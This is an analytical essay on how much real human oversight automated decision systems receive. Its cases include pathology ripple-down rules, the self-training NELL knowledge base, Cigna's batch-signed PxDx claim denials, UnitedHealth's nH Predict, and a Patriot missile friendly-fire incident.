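The case for the pathologists is that they kept control through the rules. There were about 380 cases per rule on average, so a pathologist who spent 77 seconds on a rule was deciding the comments on hundreds of reports. The 353 hours average a fifth of a second per report. Reading every report for ten seconds would have taken about 17,500 hours, most of it spent on comments that were already correct.

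The pathologist was also well placed to make a decision in those 77 seconds. She had a real patient's results in front of her and had already noticed that something was wrong. She could see which stored cases her rule would affect. She could reject the system's comment, change it or rewrite the knowledge behind it, and her decision took effect from the next report on.

Sampling also works better for rules than the count of errors in the table suggests, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake repeatedly. An average rule in the study handled about 13 cases a month. If one of them was wrong every time, a 5% sample would have roughly an even chance of including one of its reports in the first month, and a 93% chance within four months. By then, about 52 patients would have received the wrong comment, but the pathologist could prevent all the later ones with a single correction. (Some rules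 apply far more often than the average, and sampling would expose those sooner. A rule that applies twice a year might escape for a very long time.)

The method's weakness is that it gets new rules from errors that somebody notices. When a laboratory stops reading the reports that carry a certain comment, it also stops finding exceptions to the rule that produces the comment. If a new drug starts to affect a test, the pathologist may never see the patient whose report would have prompted her to add an exception. The family doctor who receives the report might object, but the laboratory adds comments largely because family doctors want a specialist's reading of the results. People keep real control over the rules only while enough reports still reach somebody who can correct them.

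### Systems that warn of their own limits

Random sampling wastes most of the reader's time on good reports. It would be better if the system could flag the cases it was likely to get wrong, but expert systems are notoriously bad at this. Compton and colleagues recall a story, possibly apocryphal, of a program that diagnosed a man as pregnant because his laboratory results fitted and it had no rule that only women become pregnant.

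Their remedy, which they call prudence, is to warn whenever a case is unusual. For every path through the rules, the system records the values it has seen for each item of data, including items that no rule mentions. Suppose every patient who has reached Rule 2 has been between 35 and 80 years old. If a four-year-old on thyroxine then reaches it, the system proposes the usual comment about the dose but warns the pathologist to check it. If she corrects the comment, the system starts a fresh record for the new rule. If she accepts it, the system widens the age range for Rule 2 to between four and 80, so a careless acceptance would switch off the age warning for later children aged four or older.

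The researchers first tested this by rebuilding 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The system warned of every error it made, but also gave needless warnings in about 40% of cases. They then ran three larger tests with simulated experts, starting each time from an empty knowledge base. One test used data from 21,822 real thyroid cases that GARVAN-ES1 had interpreted, and the other two used positions from board games.

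| Test | Errors without a warning | Needless warnings, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Medical rules, rebuilt by hand | 0% | about 40% |
| Thyroid, every error corrected | 8% | about 15% |
| Thyroid, only errors with a warning corrected | 14% | about 15% |
| Chess endgames | 19% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 14% |

The first thyroid simulation is impressive compared with reading every report. Out of 1,000 reports, roughly 26 would be wrong. The system would warn about 170, including 24 of the wrong ones. A pathologist who read only those 170 could catch at most 92% of the errors, because the other two would be among the 830 reports she never saw.

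The second thyroid simulation is closer to what happens when people check only the cases the system flags. An error that came without a warning was not corrected, so the system could repeat it, and the share of errors missed rose from 8% to 14%. About half of these misses happened because an earlier miss had left the knowledge base without a rule it needed. The authors still thought the results extraordinarily good, since only 0.4% of all cases contained an undetected error even though the system had started with no rules.

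Most of the misses occurred because the system checked one value at a time, while a case can be unusual because of a combination of values. When the researchers examined 47 missed thyroid errors by hand, nearly all involved results that were almost normal. One slightly raised value means little, but several together may call for a different comment, even though each is within the range of earlier cases. Tic-tac-toe is the extreme case, because a cross in one square matters only in relation to the other squares. The researchers considered keeping records of pairs or larger combinations of values, but expected this to produce more needless warnings.

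They proposed two ways to make the warnings easier to handle. The pathologist in the hand-built trial said he could dismiss most of the needless ones on obvious grounds, so they suggested a second set of rules to filter them. A very high TSH, for example, is no reason to doubt an underactive thyroid, even if it is the highest yet seen. They had not tested this filter. They also suggested showing each rule's "credentials", such as how many cases it had handled and how many corrections it had needed, so that a pathologist could distinguish a rule that had handled thousands of cases from one she had added last week. But a lack of corrections is good evidence only if somebody checked those cases. Under auto-validation, a rule could handle thousands more reports without a correction only because nobody had read them.

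Dazeley and Kang tried a different approach in a paper for the 2004 Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop. They thought the main problem with ripple-down rules was that an expert had to review every case. This mattered most late in development, when very few comments are wrong. Their system fed the pattern of rules triggered by each case into a neural network, which learned from whether the expert had accepted earlier conclusions and gave a warning when a pattern seemed unfamiliar. This could, in principle, pick up combinations that a check on single values would miss. Dazeley and Kang claimed that the system could predict almost every error with few needless warnings, but they had tested it only with a simulated expert and randomly generated data, and they called for trials with real users.

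Even with good warnings, the pathologists would have had to check more reports than they chose to. The thyroid system warned about 17% of cases, whereas the laboratory was checking only 3% of the reports from knowledge base A. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 17% includes the early period when almost everything was new to the system. But at a 17% rate, the pathologists responsible for A would have had to read about 8,700 reports a month instead of 1,540.

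### Expert-approved rules in 2026

The software is still in use. *Implementation of a Laboratory-Integrated Clinical Decision Support System for CKD Screening* (Tortosa-Carreres, Acevedo-Galvis and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital laboratory in Valencia that uses Pacific Knowledge Systems' RippleDown engine to screen for chronic kidney disease. The clinical team designed the rules in advance from published guidelines, a more conventional method than correcting one report at a time. In four months the system processed 10,733 requests from family doctors. Of the 10,414 it could classify, 83.2% needed no action, 15.3% led to a recommendation for monitoring, and 162 met the criteria for referral to a kidney specialist.

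Rules that run on every patient can make up for people's omissions. Among 82 patients with a worsening albumin result, a sign of kidney damage, 32 had gone at least two years without that test, and 25 of those 32 had other blood tests during the gap. The study's stated aims were to describe the system's output, the patients it referred, the missed tests and the effect on the laboratory's workload, but did not include measuring how often the comments were wrong.

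The Valencia system also shows how one approved fact can affect many patients' records. The laboratory measures albumin precisely only if a quick dipstick test is positive. The team had the system record 2.9 whenever the test is negative, just below 3, the lowest value it found when it measured 58 such samples. The system uses this value when it calculates whether a patient's albumin is rising. The choice is reasonable, but 2.9 now stands in for a measurement in the record of every patient with a negative dipstick, and a doctor who reads one report has little reason to question it.

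Newer work uses large language models, the programs behind chatbots, for the old problem of turning knowledge into rules. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *GOFAI meets Generative AI*, use them to develop expert systems. The appeal is that a model can draft rules from documents in minutes and leave the expert to confirm them. In *RvLLM* (2025), experts instead write constraints in a purpose-built language, and a program checks a language model's output against them. One expert's rule can then govern many outputs that the expert never reads, as in the pathology laboratory.

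Little or no published work seems to combine ripple-down rules themselves with language models. A model could propose the exception after a pathologist rejects a comment, with the cornerstone cases as a check, which would save her some of the 77 seconds each rule takes. If a model instead drafted the whole knowledge base, an expert working at the laboratory's pace would still need 353 hours to review the 16,558 rules, and for most of them there would be no case like Mrs Brown's to show what was wrong.

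## NELL, which learned facts faster than people could check them

The pathologists who used LabWizard wrote every rule themselves, so their knowledge base grew only when one of them corrected a report. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, a program meant to build a knowledge base mostly without their help. It collected facts from web pages around the clock and trained itself on them. During its first reported run, NELL accepted about 3,670 new facts a day. Nobody approved them one by one, and of those it accepted in the last third of the run, more than two in five were wrong.

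### How a phrase on a web page became a belief

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe the first version. The researchers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. They also supplied 10 to 15 examples of each. Four programs then looked for more:

- The pattern learner searched 2 billion sentences for wording that tends to surround known examples. Cities often follow "mayor of", so another name in that position is probably a city too.
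- The list reader looked for web pages with several known examples in a list or table, and took the other entries.
- The word-form classifier judged candidates from the other programs by their spelling and wording. A name that ends in "peak" is probably a mountain.
- The rule learner looked for regularities among the stored facts and used them to derive new ones. One of its rules was that a team that has won the Stanley Cup plays in the National Hockey League, with a probability of 0.91.

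These programs could only propose candidate facts. A fifth program, the Knowledge Integrator, promoted the best supported candidates to "beliefs", the facts that NELL treated as true. It promoted a candidate if one program gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several programs proposed it with lower probabilities.

The pattern learner calculated its probabilities as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of different patterns that produced the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, two 0.75, three 0.875 and four about 0.94. The pattern learner therefore needed four patterns to get a fact accepted on its own evidence, but one could be enough if another program proposed the same fact. NELL accepted about 57% of its beliefs because several programs agreed on them. The formula was a rule of thumb, so a score of 0.94 did not mean that 94% of such candidates had turned out to be right.

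The integrator also checked candidates for consistency. Some categories exclude each other, so it would not promote a name to "athlete" if NELL already listed it as a city. For a relation such as "plays for", the first name had to be at least a candidate athlete and the second at least a candidate team. These checks blocked many absurd combinations, but they compared new facts only with stored ones. A wrong belief stored first could block the correct one, and this version of NELL never withdrew a belief.

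After each round of promotions, the programs retrained themselves on the enlarged set of beliefs and started again. A round took about a day.

### The ten-minute supervisor

The researchers knew that a program that learns from its own output can drift. Their design allowed for 10 to 15 minutes of human interaction a day to keep NELL on track, but once the reported run had started, people only filtered rules. The rule learner ran after every ten rounds, and a person then spent a few minutes approving or rejecting the rules it proposed.

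NELL seems to have proposed about 66 new rules each time, and the reviewer approved 92% of them. If "a few minutes" means five, the reviewer spent about 4.5 seconds on each rule, whereas the expert who used TEIRESIAS typed nearly 40 responses to add one rule. A few seconds can be enough to reject an obviously bad rule, such as one the reviewer turned down that would have classified any blog in the media business as a New York newspaper.

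But very few of NELL's beliefs depended on these rules. The rule learner could only derive relations, which made up 5% of all beliefs, and fewer than 1% of beliefs depended on the rule learner alone. At least 95% of beliefs entered the knowledge base without anyone approving the fact or a rule behind it. The wording patterns produced far more facts than the rules did, and NELL used those patterns without human review.

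People could not have read all the new beliefs in the time the design allowed. NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs in 66 rounds, or about 3,670 in each daily round. Ten to fifteen minutes of review would have left 0.16 to 0.25 seconds per belief. At a more realistic ten seconds each, one day's beliefs would have taken over ten hours to read. The team never intended to have people read every belief, though a laboratory that wanted to could have hired two full-time checkers.

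The LabWizard pathologists also averaged about a fifth of a second per report. That was enough because they used the time to write rules, and because a wrong comment on one report did not train the system to make more mistakes, whereas a wrong belief in NELL became training material the next day.

### What 67 days of self-training produced

To measure NELL's accuracy, Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three periods and drew 100 beliefs at random from each. Several people judged whether each belief was correct and discussed their disagreements. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the number of incorrect beliefs from each period, based on the error rate in its sample.

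| Rounds | Beliefs added | Correct, out of 100 sampled | Wrong beliefs added (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90 | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71 | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57 | 32,700 |

By the end, 74% of NELL's stored beliefs were right and about 64,000 were wrong. With samples of 100, chance could explain some of the drop in accuracy from 71% to 57%, but not the whole fall from 90%.

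The errors were unevenly spread. The judges checked 25 beliefs from each period for 14 of the categories and relations. They found no mistakes among record labels and only one among scientists. For card games, they rated 40% of the beliefs from the first period as correct, 20% from the second and none from the last. Meanwhile, the number of new "card games" rose to 2,472 in the last period. The web is full of casino advertising, and NELL had begun to store strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games. A person looking through that category would have seen the problem within half a minute.

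Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the overall decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so it needed more accurate methods later to maintain the same precision. It also made mistakes that led it to learn further mistakes.

### Why cookies became a problem

One chain of errors started with the belief that cookies are baked goods. Cookies are also small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, and websites often mention whether these cookies "are enabled in" a browser. The pattern learner therefore treated "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good and proposed "persistent cookies". The word-form classifier also gave the phrase a high probability, because it ended in "cookies". Since two programs supported it, the integrator promoted "persistent cookies" to a belief.

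Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, an article on the project from the same year, describes how a similar mistake led to others. NELL had classified "internet cookies" as baked goods, and because people delete both internet cookies and files, it then classified computer files as baked goods too.

The rule about agreement was supposed to prevent this. If two programs each make mistakes in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. But the pattern learner and the word-form classifier had both learned from the same belief about cookies, so the second program's agreement added very little evidence.

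*Never Ending Language Learning*, a set of slides by the project's leader, Tom Mitchell, shows how much worse this can get with a single learner and no cross-checks. The learner starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Montpelier as cities, and picks up the pattern "live in". That pattern also matches "live in denial", so the learner adds "denial" to its list of cities. It then finds that "denial" often follows "traits such as", and uses that pattern to add anxiety and selfishness.

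Approving facts one at a time would not necessarily have stopped the cookie error early, because a careful reviewer would have approved the true belief that cookies are baked goods. The error began with the pattern "X are enabled in", which no reviewer saw. Carlson and colleagues suggest that NELL could ask a person about doubtful patterns like this one, since labelling a single pattern takes seconds and conveys a lot of information. Rejecting this pattern could have prevented NELL from using it to wrongly label other items as baked goods.

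This is plausible, but the 67-day run did not test it. The researchers did not run a second copy of NELL with more human checking, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the decline people could have prevented. More checking probably would not have prevented all of it, because the later facts were harder to find.

### When people checked more

The long-running version of NELL started in January 2010. According to the project's own account, reproduced on the reference website History of Information, the team then let it run unsupervised for six months, and it collected about a third of a million beliefs, 71% of them correct. Precision was between 90% and 99% for three quarters of its categories and relations, but between 25% and 60% for many of the rest.

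In June, the researchers began to review NELL's work every few weeks. They spent about five minutes on each category and relation, decided whether NELL was learning it fairly well, and if not, labelled the most blatant errors. NELL used those labels in its later training. In a July spot test, average precision was about 87%.

The reviewers still had very little time per belief. NELL had a few hundred categories and relations. If there were 300, one full review took 25 hours, which is a good deal more than 15 minutes a day but only about 0.27 seconds for each stored belief. But the reviewers could skim a category, see that it was going wrong, and label a few typical errors for NELL to learn from. This was a much better use of 25 hours than reading beliefs in order, because most of them were correct.

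The reviews may not have raised precision from 71% to 87%, because the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 71% is the share of all beliefs that were correct, while the 87% is described as an average "over all categories and relations", which may give a small category as much weight as a large one. If three quarters of the categories were at about 95% before the reviews and the rest at about 43%, such an average would already have been around 82%. The reviews may therefore have added only about five points. Their effect is also hard to isolate because the project kept adding new categories and had no unreviewed copy of NELL for comparison.

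*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence, covering almost five years. By November 2014, people had given NELL 85,088 items of feedback, nearly all of them pointing out wrong beliefs. They gave an average of 1,467 items a month, or 2.4 a month for each category or relation. Most of the feedback came from project members for the first two years, and much of it later came from website visitors. NELL held about 89 million beliefs at the time, so there was roughly one correction for every thousand beliefs. Nobody recorded how many beliefs people had looked at and found correct, so the feedback doesn't show how much of the knowledge base they had checked.

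People supplied 31% of the feedback between rounds 100 and 166, at more than five times the average rate of the other rounds. To see whether NELL was improving, Mitchell and colleagues had saved versions from ten points in its history make new predictions for 31 categories and relations, then checked each version's ten most confident predictions for each category and relation. The version from round 166 did better than the versions from rounds 261 to 731. They think the burst of feedback probably caused this temporary rise in accuracy.

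They had left out every prediction that people had already labelled, so NELL had apparently learned something from the corrections that also applied to new cases. But the advantage faded once the feedback slowed, which suggests that a self-training system needs continuing correction. This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes to the system could have contributed.

NELL did improve in the long run. The 2014 version had the best result of the ten, but 15% of its most confident predictions were still wrong. The test covered only the predictions that NELL rated highest, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the whole knowledge base was.

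### 120 million beliefs, most of them doubtful

By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million beliefs, but this total used a looser definition of "belief" than the first run had. Only 3.81 million, about 3%, met the old standard of a probability of at least 0.9 from one program or agreement between several. NELL had added these at an average of about 3,580 a round, almost the same rate as in 2010. A person reading each of them for ten seconds would have needed about 10,600 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

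Later versions could delete beliefs that lost support, so early mistakes were less likely to last. People also kept control of some decisions with wide effects. A program called OntExt proposed new relations, such as which drug has which side effect, and a person had to approve each one before NELL started collecting examples of it. NELL gained 62 relations this way. A newer program proposed 86,000, and the team considered asking NELL's Twitter followers which ones would be interesting to learn.

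Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL still could not represent time or space properly, and that some of its methods, such as the way it picked out noun phrases, could not improve through learning. It also monitored itself poorly, and kept searching for new countries for a year after it had last found a useful one. It had learned to treat phrases ending in "layer" as positions in sports teams, so it accepted "cloud layer" as well as "defence layer", and it had no easy way to detect the mistake.

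The underlying difficulty is that a program of this kind can measure whether its beliefs are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true. The team tried to get around this by estimating error rates from how often the different programs agreed. If two programs have error rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors are independent, they give the same yes-or-no answer when both are right or both are wrong:

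agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Three programs form three pairs, giving three equations for three unknown error rates. As long as each program does better than chance, the equations have a single solution, and nobody has to label any data. For example, if every pair agrees 82% of the time, each program must be wrong 10% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The calculation fails if the programs share their mistakes. If all three learned from the same bad examples and are wrong about the same 10% of phrases, they will agree every time, and the equations will give an error rate of zero. NELL's programs did not make fully independent errors, so the researchers developed a version that assumes only that more independent errors are more likely. On 15 of NELL's categories, this version's estimates were on average within one percentage point of the true accuracy. The researchers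 could establish this only by comparing the estimates with labelled answers. As of 2018, they had not yet built the method into NELL.

NELL stopped soon afterwards. The latest facts on its home page date from September 2018, and those on its Twitter feed from February 2019. Users reported on the project's Google Groups mailing list, *NELL*, in February and March 2019 that they could no longer reach the server.

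## Cigna's claim denials, signed by doctors in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, could refuse a claim because two codes on it didn't match, leaving the patient with a bill for several hundred dollars. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, signed the refusal. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with the news organisation The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

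Cigna calls the article misleading and says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but it has confirmed much of the procedure in its statements. The remaining dispute is largely about what the doctor did before signing. Patients have sued, and the main case has not reached trial.

### From two codes to a signed letter

Cigna's name for the process is PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed it with his team after Cigna asked him in 2010 to look for savings. They listed certain tests and treatments, and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. A claim then went through five steps:

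1. A patient has a test, and the doctor or laboratory bills Cigna, giving codes for the test and the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on the list for that test.
3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a medical director as a proposed denial.
5. The director signs, and Cigna sends the patient a letter explaining that the test was not medically necessary.

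The list works as a set of simple rules. One is roughly that Cigna should refuse to pay for a vitamin D test if the diagnosis is not among about 200 accepted ones.

Former employees told ProPublica that directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Two former doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna's lawyers say that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The lawyers say directors could approve the denial if they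 agreed that the service was unnecessary.

Even this account does not mention the patient's medical record, which would often contain the evidence that a denial was wrong. Suppose a doctor has good reason to order a vitamin D test, but the bill carries a vague diagnosis code that isn't on the list. The director sees a test and a code that don't match, just as he would if the test had been pointless. More time with the codes would not help him much, because he needs the patient's file to tell the two cases apart.

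### What an average of 1.2 seconds can show

The average of 1.2 seconds per case comes from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the directors worked. Cigna also gave them a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica did not publish the calculation or explain how Cigna recorded the time, but an average like this is normally the total time divided by the number of cases. If this one was calculated that way, Cigna's directors spent a combined total of about 100 hours on 300,000 denials.

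A few doctors signed most of the denials. One rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace. Another rejected more than 80,000 in two months, and a third more than 63,000 in two months. If all these figures cover the same period, the three doctors signed well over four fifths of the denials.

The directors could have divided their time in different ways and still averaged 1.2 seconds a claim. A doctor who clears 50 claims in a minute might glance at each one, or study a single claim for 50 seconds and sign the other 49 in the remaining ten. The former doctor's batches of 50 took 0.2 seconds a claim, so on average the directors spent some time on something besides signing, perhaps looking at a few claims or waiting for the next screen.

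But the average does limit how much careful reading was possible. If reading a claim carefully takes one minute, the 100 recorded hours were enough for 6,000 claims, and at least 98% of the denials would have gone without a careful reading.

The figure also doesn't show that the denials were wrong. If the code check were always right, a slower doctor would have reached the same results. The LabWizard pathologists averaged even less time per report, but they kept some control through the rules they had written. Cigna's lawyers similarly argue that directors could work efficiently by relying on coverage policies that drew on the latest scientific literature. On this view, experts had already done the medical thinking when they wrote the policies.

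This is a reasonable defence of using the list, but a less convincing defence of the doctors' signatures. The pathologists could correct a rule whenever they noticed a mistake, but neither Cigna's account nor ProPublica's describes a way for a director to change the PxDx list while signing claims. The laboratory also openly chose to release some reports unread, whereas Cigna's letters carried the name of a doctor who had supposedly judged the case.

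### Cigna's reply

The Cigna Group answered the article at length on its website, in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. Cigna Healthcare (2023) also issued the reply as a press release on 27 July 2023, three days after patients filed suit in California.

The reply describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests, and generally leaves out others, including most ultrasounds. Cigna applies it after the treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A provider in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the refused amount. The provider can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, and Cigna will then pay it automatically, or somebody can appeal.

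Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If those denials were 6% of the PxDx claims, the software handled about 5 million claims in that time, and Cigna would have received more than 30 million in total. No doctor needs to approve the 94%, so a director's judgment could only matter for the other 6%. Neither side has said how often a director looked at a proposed denial and refused to sign it. Even that override rate would not show how many of the wrong denials the directors caught.

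Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Cigna (2025) repeated in its answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is not an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Most programmers would call a procedure for matching codes an algorithm, though a very simple one. The label makes little difference to the doctor's role, because signing without checking adds no review whether or not an algorithm produced the denial.

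Cigna's comparison with Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is stronger. Cigna says that Medicare also refuses claims without an accepted diagnosis code, and gives the treating doctor no chance to discuss the refusal with another doctor. ProPublica counters that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. The trade press article *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, from RACmonitor, agrees with Cigna that such coverage rules exist for much of medicine, including in Medicare.

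Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers and their staff, and that directors have no incentive to deny claims. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". In a later article on a congressional inquiry, ProPublica noted that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it had saved or passed on. A monthly scorecard of cases cleared gives doctors a reason to work quickly, even if they aren't rewarded for denials.

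### Why careful review would have cost too much

Cigna wanted denials that took little work because its usual review process was expensive, according to Muney and other former executives. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, which can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. A vitamin D test costs about as much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay such bills without looking at them.

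In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test for nerve damage and considered adding the test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that the change would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. They also warned of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. If an ordinary review cost even $200, reviewing 17,800 claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save, so the plan only made financial sense if nobody spent much time on the claims.

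Muney defended this as efficient. He said that reviewing every rejection manually would require hiring many more directors, which would add to the cost of medicine. At five minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 full-time doctors over the two months. This is a fair objection to reading everything, and some of the tests Cigna refused were surely unnecessary. But a real review requirement would not necessarily have forced Cigna to hire those doctors, because it could have gone back to paying for many of the cheap tests.

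### What appeals can tell

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test in late 2021 confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He then went to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and, seven months after the test, found that it was justified. Cigna then paid the bill. RACmonitor objects that ProPublica left out the diagnosis codes on his claim, and that nobody can tell without them whether Cigna's software or the original bill was at fault.

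An appeal starts after the denial has taken effect. Review beforehand requires Cigna to justify a refusal before sending the letter. Once the letter is sent, the denial stands if the patient or the treating doctor does nothing, and to appeal it they have to notice the problem, gather the records and persist.

Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A low appeal rate is poor evidence that the denials were right. Former employees said many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than go through an appeal. Others may have had no reason to appeal because their provider absorbed the cost.

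The chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote to Cigna that members of its Medicare Advantage plans (private Medicare plans) appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. She suggested that if PxDx had similar rates, patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover. But prior authorisation happens before treatment and concerns different services, so the rates for PxDx may differ. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the appealed refusals may not be typical of all refusals.

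The appeal rate and the success rate of appeals leave the share of wrong denials very uncertain. Suppose 5% of 1,000 denied patients appeal and 80% of them win, making 40 successful appeals. The share of wrong denials could then range from 4%, if all 950 unappealed denials were correct, to 99%, if all 950 were mistaken. A successful appeal may also rest on new information, such as a corrected code, that the first doctor didn't have. The overturned denials show that fuller evidence changed some results, but only checking a random sample of all denials against the patients' files could show how often PxDx was wrong.

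### What the court has ruled so far

The main ruling on PxDx is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary. Cigna (2024) had argued for dismissal, saying among other things that PxDx only checked whether a plan covered a treatment. It also argued that doctors did make the decisions, since the patients' complaint described doctors using the system to deny claims.

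Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument. He found that Cigna's reading of the plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also let a claim under California law go ahead. A state statute allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

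At this stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling establishes only that a signature alone would not satisfy these plans or this statute if the facts are as alleged. The judge did not find that Cigna's doctors failed to review anything. Cigna won other parts of the motion. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found, on the evidence before him, that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

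By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides planned to question Cigna's last corporate witness in mid-October and proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position. The judge had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) tracks a similar case under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in the two cases are sharing witnesses and documents.

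### UnitedHealth and the pressure to follow a prediction

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns staff who may have had better evidence than Cigna's doctors but less freedom to use it. UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a Medicare Advantage patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Reporters at STAT, a health news site, found in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. An employee with that target could know a patient needed another week and still have a strong reason to end coverage. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions.

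The patients' lawyers claim that nH Predict is wrong more than 90% of the time, but they base this on appeals that succeeded, and few patients appeal. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed and dismissed the others.

### Laws that require a human reviewer

California already required a qualified professional to make these decisions when Cigna introduced PxDx. A newer California law, SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, specifies what the professional must consider, including the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. It applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so arguing that its software is too simple to be an algorithm would do little to help an insurer. The law doesn't set a minimum time for each case, and state insurance laws generally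 don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

Other states word their laws differently. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually and to use independent judgment. Signing 50 denials with one click would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. An insurer could still appear to comply by showing its medical directors one claim at a time and expecting them to sign just as quickly.

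In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which technology companies in six states use AI to help screen requests for certain services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. When a company recommends refusing payment, a licensed clinician must make the decision. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save it, so the clinician works for a business that can earn more from refusals. Medicare says it will adjust the payments for quality and audit the decisions.

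## Military targeting under time pressure

An air-defence crew that takes five minutes to reach a decision may be killed first, whereas a Cigna doctor who spent five minutes on a claim would only have cost the company money. Armies have therefore given machines much of the work of recognising targets, but usually keep a person to approve or stop the attack.

### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

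Patriot is an American system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at the hostile ones. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the shot, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

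The logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army first told crews not to use automatic mode. This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to carry out each step of an engagement. Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. He reports that the Army instead reduced the experience and training of its crews.

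Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet began descending towards a base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the object an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their missile destroyed the Tornado and killed both men on board.

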